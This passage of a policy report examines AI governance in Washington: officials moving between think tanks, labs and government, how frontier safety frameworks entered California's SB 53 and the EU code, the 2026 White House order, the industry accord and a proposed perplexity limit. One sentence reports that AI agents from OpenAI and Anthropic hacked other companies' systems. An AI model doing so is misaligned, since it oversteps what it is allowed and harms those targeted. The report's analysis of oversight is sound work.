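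Horizon's matching process would allow a good test of whether fellows change what their hosts do. Most fellows receive several offers, so some offices make an offer and are turned down. A researcher could compare the bills, letters and hearing questions of offices whose offers were accepted with those of offices whose offers were declined. If both groups became equally keen on export controls, the offices' own views would be a likelier explanation than the fellows' influence.

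### Eight careers

The people below are prominent, and their careers show the main directions of movement without showing how common each one is.

| Person | Career in order | Presidents served |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, 2015-18; founded CSET, 2019; White House, 2021-22; president of RAND from July 2022 | Obama, Trump, Biden |
| Tarun Chhabra | CSET and Brookings; National Security Council, 2021-25; Anthropic's head of national security policy from 2025 | Obama, Biden |
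| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown and CSET; White House, 2021-25, latterly as special adviser on AI; Johns Hopkins University from 2025 | Biden |
| Elizabeth Kelly | National Economic Council; first director of the US AI Safety Institute, 2024-25; Anthropic from 2025 | Biden |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI until 2021; founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew; head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 | Biden |
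| Sasha Baker | Adviser to Senator Elizabeth Warren; National Security Council; senior policy official at the Pentagon, 2022-24; OpenAI from 2024 | Obama, Biden |
| Michael Kratsios | White House chief technology officer, 2019-21; Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers; director of the White House science office from March 2025 | Trump |
| Dean Ball | Mercatus Center, a free-market institute; White House science office, April to August 2025; FAI from August 2025 | Trump |

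People move in every direction between think tanks, AI companies and government, under administrations of both parties. Christiano went from a lab to a non-profit and then into government, while Kratsios left government for a company and later returned to a more senior post. Ball spent about four months in the White House, where he helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, and then returned to think-tank work at a different institute. Critics usually have Chhabra's career in mind, since he went from a think tank to a powerful government post and then to a lab.

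Three of the eight careers include time at CSET. Zwetsloot also worked there, after a few months as a contractor at OpenAI and before he started Horizon, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board. A young institute with one dominant funder therefore trained or employed a striking number of the people who later shaped AI policy. An innocent reason is that almost no one else in Washington was studying AI and national security full time in 2019. Former colleagues probably also recommended one another for jobs.

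The labs seem particularly keen on national security experience. Two of the Frontier Model Forum's six directors, Baker of OpenAI and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic, have worked on security policy inside the White House, at a time when the Forum wants officials to trust it with information about threats. Sellitto worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Council and then helped to run Stanford University's AI institute.

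Kelly's move to Anthropic shows how narrowly section 207 applies. Her institute signed an agreement with Anthropic in August 2024 that let it test the company's models. An agreement with a named company is a specific matter, so anyone who personally took part in it and later joins Anthropic may never represent the company to the government on that agreement. The same person could help Anthropic prepare for a new agreement, as long as a colleague represented the company to the government. Kelly went to work on getting AI to people it might help, and there is no sign that she has broken any rule.

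### Whom they know or what they know

A company may hire a former official for connections or for expertise. If connections matter most, the official is selling access, and the public gets nothing. Hiring for expertise is easier to defend, because a lab that understands export law is less likely to break it, and an official who understands models writes better rules. Most hires involve both, so researchers look for events that change one but not the other.

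*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) measures how the revenue of lobbyists who were once congressional staff changes when a senator they worked for leaves office. The lobbyist loses a contact but still knows as much about tax or telecoms as before. Revenue fell by 24% on average, or about $182,000 a year for the typical lobbyist. The drop came when the senator left, did not follow an earlier decline, and lasted. It also appeared in a small group of unexpected departures, which makes it unlikely that clients were simply reacting to a senator's fading career.

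This is strong evidence that clients pay for access, but not that they pay only for access, since the average lobbyist kept about three-quarters of the revenue. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014) found that both connections and expertise played a role. Lobbyists tended to switch subjects when the politicians they knew moved to new committees, which an expert in one subject would be unlikely to do. But politicians also listened to a group of specialists from the other party. Connections were financially rewarded more consistently than expertise.

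Evidence from inside a regulator points the other way. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, through 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later left for firms that defend companies were on the whole tougher than the others, judging by measures such as the damages collected and whether the case named the chief executive. They should have been gentler if they were hoping to please future employers by going easy on companies, but winning hard cases makes a lawyer worth more to a defence firm. The study did find some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

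The hope of a job at an AI lab could make a government tester more thorough, much as the hope of a law firm job could for an SEC lawyer, because finding a dangerous flaw in a model demonstrates a skill that labs want. But an SEC lawyer can choose from many law firms, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. A court also decides whether the SEC lawyer won. Leniency would be hardest to see when an official drops a reporting duty from a draft, because no similar ruling follows that decision.

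The lobbying results apply best to people who become lobbyists, and demand for lobbying on AI is growing fast. A congressional aide who has handled AI for three years should have no trouble finding lobbying work. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Companies and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of lobbyist-client pairings. Many of these lobbyists also work on other subjects, so the figures are a better measure of how widely AI has spread through lobbying than of how many AI specialists work in it.

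The results apply less clearly to people who move from the White House to a think tank, because no client pays them for their contacts and they usually write papers that anyone can read. Connections could still help a scholar get a meeting or a grant, but no one has measured how much.

No public dataset seems to track AI policy careers the way these studies tracked lobbyists and lawyers. Programmes publish their successes, often without the totals needed to judge them. For example, GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* says that GovAI's alumni, affiliates and staff have worked at the National Security Council, the Senate, RAND, the Heritage Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not how many went to each. The People Lab built its study from applicants' records and commercial data on professional profiles. Horizon also has applicants' records, and a similar study of its finalists would show how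 many fellows end up at labs and whether the fellowship made that more or less likely.

### Slowing the door without losing the experts

Watchdogs often call for longer cooling-off periods. The research supports limits on contact more than limits on jobs. Lobbyists' income fell when they lost access to a particular person, and a ban on contacting that person removes much the same advantage. A one-year ban probably ends too soon, because the senator or official is often still in office when it expires. Extending the ban to two years and applying it to behind-the-scenes advice would close the largest gap in section 207.

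Banning officials from taking lab jobs after they leave government would do more harm than good. CAISI needs people who have tested frontier models, and many of them would refuse a government post if they couldn't work in their profession for two years afterwards. If the SEC lawyers are any guide, a ban would also remove a reason to do the job well. Fellows would be hurt most, because a one-year placement would keep them out of lab jobs for two years. The programmes would be left with people who had no industry experience or didn't need a salary.

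Congress could address the objection to private donors by funding the fellows itself. A senator's AI adviser would then no longer depend on a foundation with views on AI. At Horizon's standard rate, a fellow costs $150,000 a year, including payments for benefits and professional development. Congress could fund 100 fellows for $15 million a year, plus the cost of running the programme, and members of both parties could share control of the selection. Arguments about bias would continue, because somebody would still have to choose the fellows, and a hostile majority could cut the budget.

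Permanent government jobs would be even better than fellowships. The Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* (2024) describes the program's ultimate aim as getting both parties to hire their own technical staff, and Zwetsloot has argued that fellowships cannot replace expertise inside government. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. He is recruiting someone to work only on AI for the Congress that begins in January 2027, and Irwin reported that other members may do the same.

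Higher pay would help government keep policy staff, even though it cannot match the labs. Anthropic's advertised minimum salary for a policy adviser is more than a cabinet secretary earns. A raise of $30,000 or $40,000 might keep a 30-year-old aide with three years of experience who likes the work but has just had a child and would otherwise leave for a lobbying firm, though it would not persuade someone who mainly wants to be rich.

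## Whose ideas reach policy

A researcher who leaves a think tank for the White House may bring the think tank's ideas along or may carry out someone else's, so career moves alone don't show whose ideas become policy. Establishing that requires comparing what outsiders proposed with what officials adopted, and finding evidence that the proposals led to the policies.

Agenda-setting has three stages: persuading officials that a problem deserves attention, proposing a remedy, and writing the policy text. Different organisations often succeed at different stages, and each stage leaves a different kind of evidence.

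| Stage | What would suggest influence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the problem | An institute wrote about a danger before officials did, and they cited its work or asked its staff to testify | An accident or a new model alarmed everyone at once |
| Proposing the remedy | Officials adopted an unusual measure that few others had suggested | Officials asked for the proposal, or several people had the same idea |
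| Drafting the text | Wording or numbers match an outsider's draft and differ from the officials' earlier version | Both sides copied an older document |

Proposing an idea before the government adopts it does not prove influence. The White House received more than 10,000 comments before it published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, so almost every idea in the plan must have appeared in at least one of them. The evidence is much stronger when an official names the source, or when a draft changes after an outsider objects. Even citations need some care, because officials sometimes choose a policy and then look for a respectable report to support it.

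### How safety frameworks became law

The idea of frontier safety frameworks is a good one to trace because it went from a few researchers into law in about two years, and dated documents record its progress.

| Date | Document | Who wrote it | What it added | Part played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | *Model evaluation for extreme risks* | Researchers at Google DeepMind, other labs, universities and non-profits | Tests for dangerous capabilities that inform decisions on training and release | Originated |
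| September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic, drawing on METR's ideas | Capability levels that each trigger safeguards | Originated |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | British and South Korean governments, with 16 companies | A promise to publish a framework | Refined |
| November 2024 to February 2025 | Briefs on components and thresholds | Frontier Model Forum | A shared list of what a framework contains | Refined |
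| April to August 2025 | Four technical reports | Frontier Model Forum | Methods for testing, safeguards and outside assessment | Refined |
| June 2025 | California Report on Frontier AI Policy | Experts whom Governor Newsom had asked for advice | Public disclosure combined with government checks | Refined |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Independent experts whom the European Commission appointed | A framework as a way to comply with the AI Act | Enacted |
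| September 2025 | Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) | State senator Scott Wiener and the California legislature | A legal duty to publish a framework and follow it | Enacted |

METR, then called ARC Evals, has the best claim to the central idea. When Anthropic published its policy, it credited the group with originating the approach that had inspired its own. That acknowledgment is better evidence than the dates, because companies seldom credit others for a popular idea. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months.

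The Forum published its first brief on the subject after three of its members already had frameworks and the companies at Seoul had promised to write them. By then, others had named the problem and proposed the remedy. The Forum worked instead on practical questions that legislators usually don't settle themselves, such as how to define a threshold and how to test whether a model has crossed it.

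California's SB 53 gives that work some legal weight by requiring a large developer's framework to explain how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices" as well as national and international standards. The Forum's papers are the closest thing to a written form of that consensus, so a member could meet part of a legal duty by following a paper its own staff helped draft. The legislature had a sensible reason for the clause, since good practice in this field changes much faster than statutes.

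Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing and made developers liable for catastrophic harm in some cases. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. When Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, he said he was basing it on the group's recommendations. That is strong evidence that the group influenced the bill's contents.

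SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, with the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. But each company still chooses its own risk thresholds. SB 53 also omits the most demanding commitment companies made at Seoul, which was not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below agreed limits.

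People from policy institutes helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, lead author of an influential 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, was a vice-chair of the working group on companies' internal governance. Marta Ziosi, then at the University of Oxford, was a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to meet binding duties. Most leading American developers signed it, while Meta refused.

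### Carnegie and the details of SB 53

A law that lets companies write their own frameworks leaves much to the officials who apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide for these officials that Carnegie published in November 2026, examines which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

The argument for SB 53 is that governments face what the guide calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock in bad rules, and if they wait, people may get hurt. The law is supposed to produce the missing evidence by making companies disclose what they do and letting the state check it. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen the organisations that test models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate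 AI research.

Carnegie was involved at two stages. Its president at the time, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the governor's expert group, whose report first set out the "trust but verify" approach, and he is also one of the guide's 13 authors. Another author, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. His move is stronger evidence of a route into policy than a footnote in a government document would be.

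Other contributors have moved to organizations with a stake in AI policy. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, which the law regulates, and two authors are at Coefficient Giving. Dean Ball, who sat on the guide's advisory group, has joined OpenAI. Carnegie disclosed all these moves beside the authors' names, and there is no sign that the moves affected the advice.

It is too early to know how much of the guide California will use. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to update the law's definitions, including the one for a frontier model. Researchers could compare the department's recommendations with the guide and with what the companies asked for. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar laws, so a definition that works in California may spread.

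### The order that shrank

In May 2026 the White House had an executive order ready that would have created some oversight of powerful new AI models. It called off the order hours before the signing, after a top adviser and some technology executives objected, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor identified Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks among those who persuaded the White House to do so. OpenAI supported the order, so the industry was divided.

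Trump signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony, Fortune (2026) reported. The draft would have given the government 90 days to review a new model, and the final order gave it 30, according to PPC Land. The official draft, the objection and the changed number together meet the strictest test for influence over a text. But Axios also reported that Trump had not really wanted to regulate AI, so the executives were asking for something he was already inclined to give them.

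In August, officials went over a draft of the vetting process with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Secrecy may help keep attackers from learning how the government tests models, but it also prevents most think tanks from seeing the draft and suggesting improvements.

### Who wrote the September accord

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord of 29 September to a conversation involving Zuckerberg at a state dinner for China's president the week before, where he sat next to the House speaker, Mike Johnson. According to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent round a draft before the executives had lunch with Trump. Politico's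 sources said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

The accord commits the companies to three main arrangements, which Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe:

- "robust internal controls" on their AI systems
- an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work
- a committee of the board to evaluate the reports of internal and external auditors.

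The companies also agreed to work to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). None of this is law, though the text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

The published accounts credit executives and officials, not the Forum or any think tank, with drafting the document. The list of signatories also suggests that it did not come through the Forum. Forum members Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed. The other two members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not, although Jeff Bezos and Satya Nadella attended the lunch. Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed without being members.

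The accord's ideas predate it. In 2023 Jonas Schuett of GovAI argued that frontier developers needed an internal audit function that reports to the board, and in August 2025 the Forum published a report on outside assessments. If publishing first were enough to show influence, both GovAI and the Forum could claim credit for the accord. However, since 2002 American law has required much the same arrangement of internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee for listed companies' accounts. Zuckerberg has run a listed company since 2012, so he would not have needed a think tank to suggest it.

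Outside experts commented on the pact after it was signed. In Brookings' *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler objects that it leaves the companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Johnson had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fell short, but Gold and Talcott (2026) wrote in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that the pact raised questions about enforcement.

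Others saw some merit in the commitment. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) welcomed the approach but noted unanswered questions. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, but only in collaboration with the government and others. The signatories had little to lose, since they were already taking or had promised some of the measures.

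### What the task force has done since

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to handle AI policy, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should deal with AI.

At its first meeting, the White House's AI task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system for labs to give early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Clayton and the national cyber director will run a working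 group on the accord. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

The task force's leaders have used tougher language than the accord. They warned companies that late notification and failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but it is unclear what they could do about either without a new rule.

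The accord's six signatories are to hire external auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies will choose their auditors before they settle the standards that the auditors will presumably use. This schedule gives outsiders a few weeks at most to influence the standards.

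Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton would know the model well from chairing the SEC, which oversees a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine them. The SEC has to approve most of that body's rules. An AI version without such approval would give companies much more power than they have through the Forum, whose papers nobody has to follow.

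### Chip export controls

Think tanks had much more influence over the sale of AI chips to China. CSET began to study the subject soon after it opened in 2019. In January 2021 Saif Khan, one of its researchers, made a detailed case for the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to jointly restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the machines that are hardest to replace. Khan reasoned that if China could not make advanced chips, it would have to keep buying them abroad, and the United States and its allies could then refuse particular customers. In June 2022 CSET reported that nearly all of the 97 AI chips it had identified in Chinese military purchasing records were American designs.

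That October the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own limits on machine exports in 2023. By then, several people with ties to CSET, including Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan, had worked in the White House.

The case for CSET's influence is strong. CSET had published early and proposed a specific remedy, and people who knew its work well were close to the decision. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, could not stop the rules. But Washington had already pressed the Dutch government to keep the most advanced machines out of China before CSET published its main reports, so Khan was partly building on existing policy. The 2022 rules also went further on chips than Khan had proposed, because they covered all of China instead of selected customers.

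CSET's success also depended on who was president. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The security arguments had hardly changed since 2022, but he gave more weight to American sales.

### When think tanks and companies both lost

In May 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a "learning period" during which governments would postpone new AI rules. House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in their 2025 budget bill. Large AI companies dislike having to follow different laws in different states, and several then lobbied for the ban. The House passed the bill that May, but Republican governors, state attorneys general and child safety groups objected to the ban, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

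A think tank proposed the ban on state AI laws and companies lobbied for it, but elected officials rejected it almost unanimously. AI Now and other think tanks had opposed the ban, so the vote was not a defeat for think tanks in general. Trump tried again in December with an executive order against state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect a few weeks later.

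Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes AI regulation, had similar trouble with voters. It started with more than $100 million, but by October 2026 it had spent only $28.4 million and reported no new donations for the previous quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). It spent $8.2 million of that against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's frontier safety law. Bores lost his primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The PAC also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

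Hashim and Irwin attribute this mainly to voters, who "overwhelmingly want AI regulation". They also cite other reasons, including partisan mistakes and a revolt by OpenAI's staff, after which Greg Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation. They write for Transformer, whose main funder also supports AI safety, but polling gives their main explanation some support. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that September, reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

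Public opinion matters mostly at the first stage, where it can force politicians to treat AI safety as a problem. It probably helped bring about the September lunch. Being worried about AI doesn't commit a voter to audits, licences or lawsuits, so experts and companies usually choose the remedy. Some campaigns do ask for a specific one. Team Human, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) introduced to its readers, demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

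### Limits that the labs propose for themselves

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

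Any such limit needs a yardstick. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage of N words and, at each point, gives a probability p to the word that actually comes next. The score is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N words).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower is better. Models actually predict fragments of words, so labs would have to agree on how to count them. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and gives a single number, which is attractive in an agreement between competitors.

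Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model far better at hacking or research but not much better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

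Kaplan also disclosed in the reply that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that. Unless the state counts operations differently, some of the year's strongest models may be exempt from the law's requirements for each new frontier model. Anthropic would still need a framework if it had ever trained a model above that threshold. Outside researchers had estimated these figures, but Kaplan said their estimates were usually too high. Only Anthropic could correct them, and it did so less than a month before the state's recommendations on the definition were due.

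The exchange shows that labs can set much of the agenda without an intermediary. Within a week, two companies proposed a form of regulation, disputed how to measure it and released data that nobody else had. The disagreement was at least public, whereas a Forum paper would probably have left it out.

### What the Forum and Brookings write about

An organisation also influences policy through the subjects it covers again and again. From August 2025 to July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published nine briefs, technical reports and research updates, along with two comments to federal agencies and one piece of testimony. By their titles, the nine papers fall into these groups:

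| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks | 4 |
| Monitoring models, outside assessment and incident reporting | 3 |
| Security of AI agents, and copying of models by distillation | 2 |
| Work, competition, civil rights or education | 0 |

Brookings is better compared by subject than by number of publications, because a total would depend on whether one counted blog posts, podcasts and papers that mention AI only in passing. In October 2025 Brookings scholars and Yale's Budget Lab reported that AI had not yet discernibly disrupted the US job market. In January 2026 Brookings published work on which workers would find it hardest to adapt if AI took their jobs, and a long report on AI and schoolchildren. Its AI Equity Lab, led by Nicol Turner Lee, works on discrimination, and Mark MacCarthy has written a book on how regulators could increase competition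 between digital companies.

The Forum has good reasons to avoid some of these subjects. Its staff specialise in severe risks, and a meeting of six competitors to discuss competition policy would raise antitrust concerns. But officials who relied mainly on the Forum would hear a lot about pathogens and very little about wages or monopoly.

The risks in the task force's report closely match the Forum's list. The report covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, but not jobs, competition or civil rights. The Forum had written about the first three for two years, but so had government testers and many safety researchers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had also hacked into other companies' systems that year, and a president's intelligence chief would have included cybersecurity anyway.

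### Lobbying budgets for comparison

Both organisations are small compared with the lobbying industry. Tanglis and O'Grady found that the number of clients lobbying on AI rose from 304 in 2022 to 1,024 in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce hired 91 AI lobbyists in 2025, more than anyone else. Microsoft hired 63, Meta 55 and Amazon 48. All three companies belong to the Forum, which does not lobby.

| Organisation | What the figure covers | Amount |
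|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Operating revenue, 2025 financial year | $3 million |
| Brookings | Spending by Governance Studies, year to June 2025 | $14.1 million |
| Meta | Federal lobbying on all subjects, 2024 | About $24 million |
| Leading the Future | Political spending up to mid-October 2026 | $28.4 million |
| Brookings | Operating revenue, year to June 2025 | $105.9 million |

The exact amount companies spend on AI lobbying is unknown because disclosure forms do not divide the cost by subject. In 2025 there were 6,110 client-lobbyist pairings on AI. If the AI part of each cost $20,000, the total would be roughly $122 million, more than Brookings takes in for its work on all subjects. The true figure could be half that or several times as much.

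Brookings and the Forum do not need to match this spending, because a good paper can reach hundreds of officials at little cost. Lobbyists have an advantage late in the process, when a committee arguing over a clause wants an answer by evening and scholars may not know the clause exists.
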